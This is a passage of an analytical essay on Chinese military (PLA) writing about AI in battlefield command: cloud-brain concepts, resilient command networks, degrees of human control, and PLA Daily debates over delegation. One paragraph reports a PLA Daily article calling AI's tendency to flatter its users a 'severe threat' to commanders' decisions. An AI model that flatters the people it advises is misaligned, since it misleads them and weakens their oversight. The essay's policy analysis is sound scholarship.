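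Li's wording is closer to the rest of the theory than Dong's is. Controlling a commander's will, so that the commander does what the PLA wants, is a far more ambitious goal than leaving the commander unable to decide. In the older theory, the PLA breaks radios, radars and command posts, and the enemy loses the will to resist because its system has stopped working.

Takagi counted only 14 PLA Daily articles on operations in the cognitive domain, compared with 40 on military decision-making, and much of what he reports from those 14 concerns public opinion. These counts can't show what the PLA would do in a war, but it's hard to see control of the enemy's will as the core of a literature with so much more about making better and faster decisions.

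Takagi questions whether the idea would work. He compares it to Giulio Douhet's prediction in the 1920s that bombing capitals would frighten citizens into forcing their governments to stop fighting. Bombing did not have that effect in the Second World War.

### The PLA's own command post

If command posts are such good targets, the PLA's own are too, and they may be even better ones because the party prefers centralized command, which means more decisions are made there.

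The PLA's main answer to attacks on its command system is redundancy. Engstrom describes an alternate command post that mirrors the main one, with the deputy commander there ready to take over. The main post is probably underground. Forward posts are often mobile and may be at sea or in the air, and a rear post runs logistics. To protect the networks, PLA authors propose extra channels, backup frequencies, decoy transmitters and ways to restore a damaged system to an earlier state. Li Minghai, whom Iida cites, says the "cloud brain", an AI-supported command network linking dispersed units, could reconfigure itself after a cyberattack and keep making decisions.

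These sensible precautions would make a single strike much less likely to disable command, but handing over to the alternate post takes time. If the deputy in the coastal example needs 20 minutes to get it running, four targets appear in that time and the batteries, using their own sights, engage perhaps one. An enemy who knows this would time the main attack for those 20 minutes. The alternate post may also be less capable than the main one. In one textbook, both have departments for operations, intelligence and support, but only the main post has departments for communications and mobilization.

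Dispersed command posts need more data links between them, and the theory treats such links as among the first targets to attack. AI could add another weakness that dispersal doesn't fix. If the main and alternate posts use the same model, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the other. An alternate post protects against this only if its staff can reach a different judgment, either by using different software or by being willing to overrule the model.

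Cut-off units also need permission to act. The standing order kept the coastal batteries firing because the commander had delegated some authority in advance. A PLA commander could do the same, but the center would give up control of every decision delegated this way.

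## Operational theory: the military brain and the combat cloud

PLA authors often describe AI in the command post as a military brain, a command brain (指挥大脑) or a cloud brain. Depending on the author, the brain can be a system that advises the commander, software that many units share over a network, or only a figure of speech.

### What the authors mean by a brain

Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen described the command brain in the PLA Daily on 21 January 2020. In Iida's summary, they call today's command information systems "external tools of the human brain", whereas a command brain would be an extension of the commander's brain, and the two would decide together. At the river, today's systems would show the commander where the armoured column is, while a command brain would point out, unprompted, that it looks like a feint.

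It's unclear how literally to take this. Kania reports that PLA writers expect command through "brain-machine integration, enabled by cloud infrastructure", and she discusses it alongside research on brain-computer interfaces. But Xu's description would also fit an officer and a program exchanging suggestions on a screen. Either way, the AI serves as an adviser to the commander at the center, which suits the party. CSBA, a Washington think tank, found PLA authors predicting that human-machine collaboration would immeasurably improve centralized decision-making.

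Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote about the cloud brain in the PLA Daily on 15 January 2019. *A Smarter Battlefield?*, Brent Eastwood's February 2019 article for the Jamestown Foundation, breaks the idea into parts. A "smart cloud" would provide situational awareness, a "net" would join decision-making to weapons control, and the cloud brain would link combat units to an intelligent network. Iida adds that the cloud brain would have a central role in gathering information and in command. So the units would be far apart but share one system. Li doesn't seem to be proposing a network of separate advisers that could disagree with each other.

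Accounts of Li's job differ. Eastwood calls him a PLA Daily analyst, probably because the article appeared there. Howard Wang and John Dotson, in Jamestown Foundation's *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (2019), describe him as a senior colonel who directs the university's National Security Studies Institute. A Chinese version of their article, on the website of Taiwan's defence ministry, calls him deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response in the university's National Security College. This version fits better with Iida's account, which also places him at the college. Li is therefore a fairly senior academic who does not buy or run command systems.

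A May 2021 article in PLA Daily uses the brain image most loosely. It calls sensors "touch nodes" and data links "nerves", and says intelligentization improves the force's "brain", a word the article itself puts in quotation marks. "Brain" here means little more than an army's ability to understand what is happening. Translation can also make the vocabulary look more technical than it is. One of six keywords that Xinhua listed for intelligent operations in 2018 was 泛在云联, roughly "ubiquitous cloud connection". Eastwood's article translates it as "full use of AppCloud", which sounds like a product name.

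Wu Mingxi's book *Intelligent wars* is broader, offering theoretical frameworks, ideas for applications and criteria for evaluating military AI. Its examples include the tracking of Osama bin Laden, the American strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and the drone war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Most of these involve finding and attacking particular people or vehicles, so they are weak evidence that software could advise a headquarters on a whole campaign, where the hard part is often deciding what to attack and why.

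### One report up, one order down

Several articles combined give the fullest picture of the proposed system, which has five layers: sensors with small computers attached, a network, shared data and computing, models that assess and plan, and the commander's interface. Suppose a drone at the river sees the armoured column.

The first layer is the drone itself and any computer near it. The May 2021 article predicts a "battlefield internet of things" and edge computing, which means processing data close to the sensor. One reason is limited bandwidth. If ten drones share a radio link that carries 8 megabits a second and each video stream needs 4, only two can send video. If each drone's own software instead sends a short text report of 8,000 bits every second, all ten together use 1 per cent of the link. But headquarters then receives a conclusion, such as "30 armoured vehicles, heading south",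 without a picture. The report will not mention the missing bridging equipment unless someone programmed the drone to look for it.

The other reason is speed. The same article puts the observe-orient-decide-act loop at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost nothing for the drones in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. These figures probably measure the time from finding a target to hitting it, since no army replanned a campaign in ten minutes in 2003. They are therefore better evidence for putting computers near weapons than for giving generals an AI adviser.

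The network carries the drone's report to where it can be checked against other reports. In the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) treat integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization. A good model at headquarters is of little use if half the radars send their data in a format it can't read.

A February 2020 article in PLA Daily proposes pooling satellite images, drone reconnaissance, undersea detection, electronic signals and other data within a single framework of time and position. Without one, if a drone's clock runs two minutes behind a radar's, a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour appears in two places a kilometre apart, and the software may count it twice. The article also proposes that machines take over most of the cleaning and sorting of data, with people assisting. It calls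 the system that interprets the results "cloud storage + cloud computing + cloud intelligence".

The "intelligence" in that formula is the fourth layer, where machine learning would draw on stores of knowledge, rules and models. At the river, the knowledge store might list the vehicles an armoured brigade normally brings, one of the rules might be that crossing a river takes bridging equipment, and a model might estimate when the column will arrive. The software combines these to rate the attack a probable feint. Li expects a "digital staff" (数字参谋) to take over some decision-making at this point. He calls the resulting contest an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), in which the side with better algorithms predicts the battle more accurately and finds better ways to fight it.

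Predicting the battle includes predicting the enemy's reactions. Wang and Dotson connect Li's idea to "war control", an older PLA ambition to raise or lower the intensity and scope of a war as policy requires. A commander can only do that safely with a good idea of how the enemy will respond, and Wang and Dotson suggest that people can't predict this well enough. Li's algorithms would have to do so, though the enemy has good reason to hide how it would respond.

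The commander's interface is at the top. A March 2021 article in PLA Daily on precision strikes proposes combining machine analysis with human thinking and experience to identify the core of the enemy's command system. It cites the hunt for bin Laden as an example, crediting big-data analysis with finding him. The usual account gives more credit to intelligence officers who spent years tracing his courier, so the case may be stronger evidence for the human contribution than for the machine's.

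The commander then decides to send half the reserve and keep the rest for the north. Planning software would turn this decision into a message to each company with its route and departure time. The network would deliver the messages, and a computer in the reserve's command vehicle would check the routes against the latest local reports. If a bridge on one route is down, the computer could propose a detour and send the change back up the chain of command. The companies would acknowledge their orders, and their positions would become data for the next round of planning. This would improve on radio and paper, though mostly by speeding up paperwork.

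### When the link fails

Li's cloud brain could reconfigure itself after a cyberattack only if it still had another communication path to each unit, and jamming could block all of those paths at once.

In *Research on Intelligent Combat Architecture Based on Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a system that can keep working when communication links fail. Two of the five authors belong to PLA Unit 93145, and the rest work at engineering institutes in Shanghai. They argue that traditional centralized architectures are slow, need too much bandwidth and recover poorly from damage. Their alternative has a cloud platform, edge nodes and combat terminals, and it can run in three modes. When all links are up, the three layers share the work. If the cloud is out of reach, the edge nodes continue without it, and if the edge nodes are also lost, each terminal works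 alone.

The design also needs a rule for where to run each calculation, a problem engineers call computation offloading. In a simple version, the total delay is the sending time plus the processing time. Suppose a drone's own computer takes 20 seconds to analyse an image. A nearby edge node needs 3 seconds for sending and 4 for processing, while the cloud needs 10 for sending and 1 for processing. The edge node is fastest, at 7 seconds. If jamming raises the sending time to 30 seconds for both, the image should be processed on the drone. The system can therefore shift gradually toward local computing as its links get worse.

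If the cloud runs at the theater command and the river headquarters has an edge node, the node can still combine reports from local drones and draft plans when the link between them fails. But it no longer receives data from the rest of the front, so it could miss the quiet in the north, which may be the best clue that the column is a feint. The reserve also belongs to the theater command, so the local staff, like the coastal batteries, can act only if someone has delegated the authority beforehand.

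When the link is restored, the theater command's map may still show the column where it was 20 minutes ago, while the local node's map shows it halted in a wood. If the theater's planning software sends orders before the two maps agree, it could move the reserve based on old information.

Cui and colleagues tested the architecture by reasoning through typical combat scenarios and by running a simulation on their own engine. They report lower communication load, faster responses and better resilience. These tests are better evidence than an essay, but neither involved a real jammer.

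### How distant is the battle brain?

Li's article is far less specific. He mentions a neural network that would improve the cloud brain's information and decisions, but Eastwood finds that he "offers no concrete steps to make it a reality". An engineer would need to know at least what data to train it on and how to tell a good decision from a bad one. Li also wants the system to reach ordinary soldiers, but Eastwood can't see how it would. Li looks to quantum computing for fast planning. According to Iida's summary, he also anticipates AI with deeper self-awareness that makes strategic decisions without human involvement.

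Eastwood thought in 2019 that capabilities like the cloud brain might be "many decades away". That estimate now looks too long for parts of the idea, since language models can already summarise reports and draft a plausible plan, though a plausible plan may not work against a thinking enemy.

Meia Nouwens, a senior fellow at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, wrote in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (October 2025) that PLA researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development after uses such as unmanned systems, but a distant one. Outsiders lack systematic and reliable information about what the PLA's forces use, so she doesn't claim to know exactly how far it has got.

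She names political risk, bias, unreliable systems, and a shortage of trustworthy data and talent as obstacles. The PLA hopes to ease the data shortage with AI-enabled simulations, which would train troops who have never fought and produce training data for an eventual command brain. The simulations could help with routine matters such as fuel use or march times. But simulations of the enemy's behavior reflect what their designers already believe, and a model trained on them would mostly learn those beliefs.

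Politics also affects the data. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that officers frightened by purges will overstate their units' readiness, and that the false reports will end up in decision-support software. Direct sensor data is much less exposed to this. In the river example, the system might track the enemy column accurately while listing 40 working tanks in the reserve when there are 28. Yet Nouwens thinks continued corruption among senior officers could also make leaders want AI-enabled command as a way around disloyal ones. Leaders' distrust of their officers could then both increase demand for the system and make its data less reliable.

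Other analysts expect results sooner. In June 2025 Kania judged that in a future crisis the PLA "would be poised to leverage highly resilient, advanced command information systems". According to Lim, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's intelligentization is further along than most observers assume. PLA purchasing requests for AI decision support, described in CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, support this view.

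These views are more compatible than they seem. The PLA can have an advanced, resilient command information system without anything like a command brain, and it can prototype a dozen separate decision aids without integrating them. Nouwens is probably right about the integrated system, and Bresnick and colleagues about the separate aids. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) also credits the PLA with experimental successes but finds that expectations exceed demonstrated capabilities. It argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around the PLA's lack of combat experience, which may hide weaknesses in training, cooperation between services and campaign design. A command brain would inherit those weaknesses because it would have to learn from the PLA.

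### What a concept paper can establish

The Washington Times (2019) wrongly reported Li's article as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI. Wang and Dotson, writing in April 2019, knew of no official doctrinal publication that had adopted his ideas, so they didn't regard them as authoritative. But they took his posts, and the state institutions that published him, as signs that people who work on doctrine were considering such ideas.

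A concept paper can therefore show when an idea was in circulation. Counting mentions adds little here, since Iida, Eastwood, Wang and Dotson, and the Washington Times all discuss the same article by Li. More detailed papers also give outsiders something to check. For instance, an analyst who has read the paper by Cui's group can look in reports of a PLA exercise for signs that a local headquarters kept its picture of the battlefield after losing the link to the theater command, and that its commander had the authority to act on it.

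## Doctrinal debate: which decisions stay with people, and at what level

A commander who has lost contact with headquarters needs to know which decisions are theirs to make and, if AI is involved, which are left to the machine. PLA authors' usual formula is that command should be human-led and machine-assisted. In a 2026 PLA Daily article, for instance, the author credits algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing huge amounts of information, but leaves understanding complicated situations, making value judgments and bearing final responsibility to people.

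The formula leaves open how much the human must contribute to a decision. Suppose software at the river ranks three plans. One commander accepts the top plan after ten seconds, while another questions the ranking for ten minutes and chooses the lowest-ranked plan. Both decisions count as human-led, though the machine had nearly all the influence over the first. It's also unclear whether the human in charge should be an officer on the spot or a general 500 kilometres away.

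### In, on and out of the loop

PLA authors describe degrees of human control with three terms that other militaries also use. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless someone stops it. With humans out of the loop, it acts alone within limits that people set beforehand.

Suppose one officer supervises six launchers, and the software for each proposes a shot every 30 seconds. That makes 12 proposals a minute, and the officer needs 20 seconds to check one. With the officer in the loop, at most three shots a minute can be approved, and the other nine proposals wait. With the officer on the loop, the launchers can fire all 12, but nine go unchecked. With the officer out of the loop, nobody checks any of them, and the outcome depends on whether the software's limits were sensible.

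Lim finds that the PLA Daily treats the three terms as a progression in which commanders delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. This is slightly odd, because a commander who can still intervene is on the loop by the usual definition. The newspaper's writers may mean that the commander sets the limits and can recall the system later. Either way, having the authority to intervene doesn't guarantee the ability to do so. The officer with six launchers has authority over all 12 shots but time to check only three, and can't stop any of them if the link fails.

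An April 2023 PLA Daily article proposes limited autonomy for uncrewed vehicles and aircraft working in teams with crewed ones. People would specify the start and end of a task and the constraints along the way. The uncrewed machines would then keep formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from the crewed platform fairly independently. According to the article, uncrewed platforms at the time had little autonomy and were poorly suited to fast, fierce combat, so this was still a goal.

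### What the texts assign at each level

Li Minghai went much further in a January 2019 article on the cloud brain, looking forward to AI that makes strategic decisions without people. In May 2020, a contributor to the PLA Daily warned instead that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy, and that a misjudgment in automated strategic decision-making would be devastating.

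According to Сизов's Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's coverage, the two 2026 articles in China Military Science also differ. Zhu, the head of the Army Engineering University, wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. (Сизов gives his name as Чжу Сяоцянь, normally Zhu Xiaoqian in English, but the Ukrainian rendering may have distorted it.) The other article, by scholars from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposed using algorithms and big data to help commanders process information and develop their own plans.

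The table also includes the PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024, which makes the fullest case for human control. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post story from January 2025, describes it in detail. Few of these authors specify a level, so the table mostly follows Yuan Yun and colleagues, who in 2019 classed decisions on war and peace as strategic, planning and allocation as campaign, and targeting and firing as tactical.

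| Level | Text | Left to people | Given to machines | Disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Li Minghai, January 2019 | Nothing, for some future decisions | Strategic decisions, once AI has deeper self-awareness | The May 2020 article |
| Strategic | PLA Daily, May 2020 | Supervision, which the author fears losing | No final authority; the author warns against automated strategic decisions | Li |
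| Strategic | Xi–Biden understanding, November 2024, in The Star | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Not specified | Li, if he meant to include nuclear weapons |
| Campaign | CMC Joint Staff Department, August 2016, in Kania | Command | Support for planning and decisions | Zhu, possibly |
| Campaign | Zhu, 2026, in Сизов | Not specified | Optimal plans and real-time decisions | The human-machine article |
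| Campaign | Human-machine article, 2026, in Сизов | Developing the plan | Processing information and helping with the plan | Zhu |
| Tactical | PLA Daily, March 2021 | Judging, with machine help, which targets matter most | Sorting data, recognising targets and predicting their movements | None of the others |
| Tactical | PLA Daily, April 2023 | Setting the task and its limits | Moving, avoiding threats and carrying out orders | The December 2024 article, if the orders include firing |
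| Tactical | PLA Daily, 31 December 2024 | The final decision | Analysis, suggestions and execution | Zhu, and possibly the April 2023 article |

All of these authors want machines to do more of the analysis, and they disagree mainly about who makes the final choice. The two journal articles may disagree less than they appear to. Сизов's report opens by describing both as efforts to help commanders decide faster, so "automate" may be stronger than what Zhu meant.

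At the strategic level, the texts differ greatly in authority. Xi's understanding with Biden was a commitment by the head of the PLA, while Li was an academic predicting a distant future. But Xi's commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not rule out using AI to warn a leader of an incoming attack.

The levels also overlap more than they appear to in the table. The May 2020 author imagines a fully automated battlefield on which AI immediately locks on to targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers. Picking a target is a tactical decision in Yuan's scheme, but destroying a missile silo could start a nuclear war. A rule that reserves strategic decisions for people therefore also needs to list the tactical decisions that have strategic consequences.

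### The case for a human final decision

The December 2024 article combines two descriptions of the human role. In one, "humans plan and AI executes", with some human oversight. In the other, machines analyse the data and suggest actions, and commanders make the final decisions. These can lead to very different systems. Someone approves each action if AI only suggests, but if AI executes, the human decision might come an hour before the shot, and the machine may have to work out many of the details.

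The article's main argument is that a person must take responsibility for what AI does, because AI can't. Lim quotes a similar 2025 article that argues only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. He notes that PLA Daily writers who make this case mostly discuss commanders and battlefields, and much less often party control.

This is a good reason to make someone responsible for the result, but it doesn't show that this person must approve every action. An officer who orders a minefield is responsible for the mines without choosing which vehicle sets one off. Approval can also become a formality. If the officer with six launchers approved all 12 shots every minute, the PLA would have someone to blame but little added protection against mistakes.

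The article also argues that people are more creative than AI. It says a commander can respond to events as they happen and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within predefined boundaries and often responds without originality. This is weak as a general claim about AI. In 2016 AlphaGo played an excellent move against Lee Sedol that commentators at first thought was a mistake. But AlphaGo had a fixed definition of winning. At the river, a commander might decide that the crossing no longer matters and that the real opportunity is in the north. Software assigned to defend the crossing would have to go outside its task to suggest this.

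Nobody can fully see how a complex model reaches its answer. The December 2024 author expects a human final decision to protect against errors from this "black box". It can do so if the commander has time and some independent information, such as the drone video at the river. A commander who sees only "97 per cent likely: real attack" has nothing to check it against, and people tend to accept a machine's advice anyway.

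Later PLA Daily articles make this worry more specific. In 2026 one PLA Daily author argued that AI had hidden the uncertainty of command in every link of the chain rather than removing it. Another article, reported by the South China Morning Post in June 2026, called AI's tendency to flatter its users a "severe threat". If a model agrees with whatever the commander already believes, the commander's final decision is a much weaker safeguard. Both articles describe problems with the human-led model that the formula is supposed to solve.

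The December author also argues that people typically make the final decision even in highly automated systems, and gives missile defence as an example. But Phalanx, the US Navy's last-ditch defensive gun, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. A missile detected 20 kilometres away and flying at 900 metres a second reaches the ship in about 22 seconds, so an officer who needs 20 seconds to check each missile has time to check only one.

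### The case for delegation

Speed is the usual argument for giving machines more authority. The May 2021 PLA Daily article that lists ever-shorter times from the Gulf War to Nagorno-Karabakh calls decisions based only on a commander's experience "dull and slow". Its author thinks war is entering an age of instant kills, in which an advantage disappears almost as soon as it appears.

The May 2020 author explains why armies might delegate decisions to machines even if they think it dangerous. Even if two rivals would both be safer with people making every decision, each worries about being slower if the other automates, so both automate. The author calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems safest for itself and both end up worse off. Faster decisions are an advantage in battle, but they also leave an opponent less time to respond, which makes striking first more tempting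 and could make war more likely.

The volume of data is a reason to want machine assistance, but it is a weaker argument for machine authority. If a headquarters has eight units and can give each one any of five tasks, there are 390,625 combinations. No staff can compare them all, but software can rank them and leave the commander to choose from a shortlist of the best. Data volume becomes a reason for machine authority only when no one has time to read that shortlist.

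A stronger argument for letting machines act without permission is that communications may fail. An uncrewed vehicle that needs permission for every action becomes useless once the enemy jams its link, and PLA theorists expect both sides to attack links early. But if there are officers at the other end of the link, headquarters can delegate to them instead of to a machine.

### A lost link and a moving target

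Suppose a headquarters orders a missile battery to destroy an enemy mobile radar at a crossroads before PLA aircraft fly past at 14:30. At 14:02 jamming cuts the link between the headquarters and the battery. At 14:05 the radar drives away at 30 kilometres an hour, so by 14:15 it could be anywhere within five kilometres of the crossroads, an area of almost 80 square kilometres. The battery is still linked to its own drone, which finds a vehicle parked in a village. The battery's software rates the vehicle as 85 per cent likely to be the radar.

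If headquarters keeps the final decision, the battery has to wait until the link comes back at 14:40, and by then the aircraft have flown past a working radar.

If the battery commander is allowed to decide, they have 15 minutes to look at the video, and they know the purpose was to protect the aircraft. Many mobile radars can't operate while moving, so the commander might fire at the open ground beside the village to force the vehicle to leave. This could protect the aircraft without hitting any houses, even though nobody had ordered it.

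Suppose the launchers are uncrewed and headquarters has authorized their software to hit this type of radar, within ten kilometres, before 14:30, if it is at least 90 per cent confident. The software is less confident than that, so it holds fire and the aircraft are again exposed. If the threshold were 80 per cent, it would fire into the village. If its confidence scores are accurate, about 15 in every 100 such shots would hit something other than the radar.

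In this case, leaving the final decision to a person looks fairly attractive, but only if that person is at the battery. The battery commander can bear responsibility, use judgment and check the software about as well as a general can, and can do so in time. If the decision stays at headquarters, those benefits are lost as soon as the link fails. Speed would favour the software only if the radar stopped for less time than the commander needed, say 40 seconds.

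Neither the commander nor the software can know what headquarters has learned since 14:02. An attack might be pointless if someone cancelled the flight at 14:10, and it would be a disaster if PLA scouts had captured the radar. The commander might recognise the scouts on the video, but the software probably wouldn't unless someone had trained it to. The 14:30 time limit helps in both cases because it ends the authority to fire once the original reason has gone. Limits like this would be useful whether the PLA delegates to officers or to machines.

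### Central control and "subjective initiative"

AI could help the PLA centralize command or delegate it. Suppose a request passes through three headquarters, and each needs ten minutes to assess it. If AI cuts each assessment to two minutes, the answer comes in six minutes instead of 30. A theater commander could then make many decisions that used to be too urgent to send up, and might start directing individual companies. This use of AI fits Mayer's reading of the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, in which AI speeds up centralized decisions.

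The same software could also go to lower units, giving a battery commander analysis that once required a large staff. That would make delegation safer, since the commander could make better decisions alone. Which of these happens depends mostly on who gets the authority.

The PLA wants frontline officers to show "subjective initiative" (主观能动性), a term from Chinese Marxism for people's capacity to change their circumstances through conscious effort. Kania cites a November 2024 PLA Daily article by Wu Nan titled "Giving full play to the subjective initiative of frontline commanders". In her view, the PLA balances unified, centralized command at the strategic level against this need for initiative in a confusing battle. Theater commands might centralize some missions and delegate others, and she thinks they appear to be training to do so.

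Initiative of this kind may not include permission to change the plan. The battery commander could show it by finding the radar after it moves and attacking it as ordered. Firing beside the village to keep the radar moving requires more freedom, because it replaces the ordered action with another. An officer may reasonably wonder whether newspaper praise for initiative would protect them if that went wrong.

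Kania is fairly optimistic about the PLA's ability to adapt. She finds its approach to AI in command "relatively pragmatic" compared with the American and NATO debate, because the PLA looks for whatever works in combat and doesn't treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. This seems to conflict with Lim's finding that the PLA Daily affirms human authority more and more often, but the official line leaves a lot of room for pragmatism. If a commander sets limits and keeps the right to intervene, the PLA can call a system human-led even when the system makes most of the detailed choices.

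She also argues that the PLA's reforms count against claims that it is too inflexible to change. In January 2016 it set up joint operations command centers for the CMC and the theater commands, which run in peacetime so that the PLA need not improvise them in wartime. It has also tried to train lower-level commanders to make decisions. The new command centers are solid evidence that the PLA can reorganize when its leaders order it to, but weaker evidence that a junior officer would act without orders, which is what the battery needs.

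The contrary view is that centralization will hold the PLA back. Officers who expect punishment for a wrong decision will wait for instructions, and AI that delivers instructions faster will reinforce that habit until jamming cuts the link. Lim doesn't argue exactly this, as he is more concerned with false reporting, but some of his material supports it. He cites Rob Pierce's prediction that fear of visible failure will lead to scripted exercises, which give officers little practice at initiative. He also reports that CMC disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". If some results are fabricated, reports of successful training in delegation deserve some suspicion.

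Both views could be right about different kinds of delegation. A party worried about disloyal officers may find it easier to delegate to software, which follows limits set by the center and has no political patron. When the link fails, the center's rules would still govern the launcher. Delegating to a machine can therefore preserve central control, and the PLA could adapt to it quickly. But people have to write the rules before the battle, and a rule that worked for a radar at a crossroads may not work for one in a village.

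Delegating to officers is harder because it requires trusting their judgment when nobody senior can watch. A 2026 PLA Daily article, "Military rules come before algorithms" (军规先于算法), argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organization, tactics and command. For AI, those changes would include telling a battery commander in advance which decisions are theirs and honouring that promise even when a decision turns out badly.

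## Evidence from the official press: weak commanders and the case for AI

Delegating decisions to a battery commander only works if that officer can decide well alone, and since 2015 the PLA's own newspapers have complained that some commanders can't. In October of that year, a PLA Daily article listed five things these officers could not do: judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops, and deal with the unexpected. The PLA calls these the "five incapables" (五个不会).

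Dennis Blasko (2019) quotes the original Chinese sentence in a footnote in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities*. In the original, the commanders fail at these tasks when they are away from their staff (离开了机关). English summaries, including Blasko's, tend to omit this condition. Some commanders may do well enough at headquarters, with experienced staff officers around them, but struggle at a forward post or after jamming has cut them off.

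### What software could do for each failing

A commander who can't judge a situation might see an armoured column at a river and assume it is the main attack, even though it has no bridging equipment. PLA authors have proposed many software tools that would prompt the commander with an assessment. These would help an officer who had overlooked the missing equipment, but would be less useful to one who couldn't tell whether the assessment made sense.

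Understanding what superiors intend is harder to automate. Suppose the theater command wants the river held for two days so that forces in the north can regroup. A commander who misses that purpose might win the first hour's fighting but use up the whole reserve. A language model could compare the draft plan with the written order and flag the conflict, but it couldn't supply a purpose that the theater command had left out. In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, Tang points to recent PLA Daily articles on how well front-line commanders carry out their superiors' intent. Tang thinks the articles show that senior officers are worried about how to balance commanders' autonomy with political control, a problem software can't settle.

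Software can draft several plans and rank them, which may make it easier for a hesitant commander to choose. But hesitation can also come from being used to sharing responsibility. From company level upward, commanders share it with political officers, according to War on the Rocks. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, adds that all major decisions go to a vote of the unit's party committee, where the political officer is secretary and the commander is deputy secretary. The PLA allows exceptions in urgent cases, so the commander at the river could probably act without a vote, but he would still have had little practice at taking responsibility alone.

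Deploying troops suits software best, because much of the work is calculating distances, fuel and weapon ranges. Officers could use this help because a combined-arms battalion commander may direct companies and platoons from up to ten branches. Blasko reports that many of these commanders had no formal training in what each branch could do. A report covered by The Jerusalem Post describes a similar problem among senior officers, who tend to stay within one service and one specialty. Planning software could show an infantry officer that the artillery was out of range, but it probably would not make that officer confident about commanding artillery.

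The PLA tested its generals' handling of surprises in June 2018. PLA Daily (2018) reported that the army's headquarters sent six sets of unexpected developments at once to Fan Chengcai, commander of the Central Theater Command's ground forces. His command post quickly produced charts, and he began with the most threatening development. The exercise took less than 20 minutes. AI might have prepared the charts faster. But the newspaper also said that no plan can cover every surprise, and a model trained on past cases has much the same weakness. Fan also had his staff with him, so the test was easier than the situation in the 2015 complaint.

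A digital staff could address that complaint because software can travel with an officer who struggles without human advisers, but the officer would then depend on it and be without help again if it failed. The navy already has this problem with human advisers, as senior "instructor captains" go to sea to guide a ship's captain and staff. When someone proposed ending this "baby-sitting" in 2018, a flotilla commander agreed that captains must learn to command independently but wanted to make the change slowly.

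### Does the PLA see AI as the remedy?

In their CSET study of PLA purchasing notices, Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul write in the summary that the PLA views decision-support systems as "a means of compensating for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps". Later, the study says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for this reason. The endnote for the claim cites an earlier essay by Bresnick in *Foreign Affairs*, not a Chinese document. The study quotes no notice that gives the buyer's motive, so the quoted notices can't confirm the claim.

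Chinese texts give reasons other than weak commanders for wanting AI. The May 2021 PLA Daily article that calls decisions based only on experience "dull and slow" comes closest to criticizing commanders, but its stated problem is the mass of fast-changing battlefield data, which would overwhelm a good commander too. Dong Jianmin's 2019 argument was about the limits of human brains in general. An April 2026 PLA Daily commentary cites the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The PLA researchers behind a laboratory "virtual commander" did mention a shortage of senior officers, according to CASAWI's *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, but they meant that too few were free to take part in simulations.

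When PLA sources propose a remedy for the five incapables, they usually propose training. Blasko's examples include 17 army exercises in 2016 and courses for senior officers in all four services in the summer of 2018. In December 2018, however, Xi blamed the problems described by a related slogan on the management system, the joint command system, the structure of the force and slow policy reform.

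The CSET claim is still plausible. The PLA Daily publishes both criticism of commanders and enthusiastic articles about AI, and an officer could easily connect the two without saying so in writing. But the claim remains an inference by American analysts about what the PLA wants.

### Lim's count of the PLA Daily

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, tested the stronger idea that AI might substitute for weak commanders. He collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He found almost no support for substitution. The number of articles that explicitly gave the commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

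Lim concludes that the more the newspaper writes about intelligent warfare, the more often it affirms human authority. Articles affirming the commander's authority did increase by 108 between 2018 and 2025, but growth in AI coverage accounts for 72 of them. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, and the share affirming the commander's authority rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. If the share had stayed at 4.7 per cent, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025, 36 fewer than there were.

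Articles that link AI to command are a fairer comparison, because a story about a cargo drone need not cover who makes the final decision. Lim says these articles roughly tripled. If they exactly tripled, proportional growth would have turned 45 articles into 135, leaving only 18 unexplained. The newspaper's emphasis on human authority may therefore have hardly changed, which fits Lim's finding that the message has been consistent since the early years of the AI boom.

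Lim searched the full text of each article for Chinese keywords and for combinations of phrases that appeared near each other. An article counted if it used wording, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", that placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a person. No person or automated classifier then sorted the articles by meaning. This kind of search can cover far more text than anyone could read. By comparison, Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed just over 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers.

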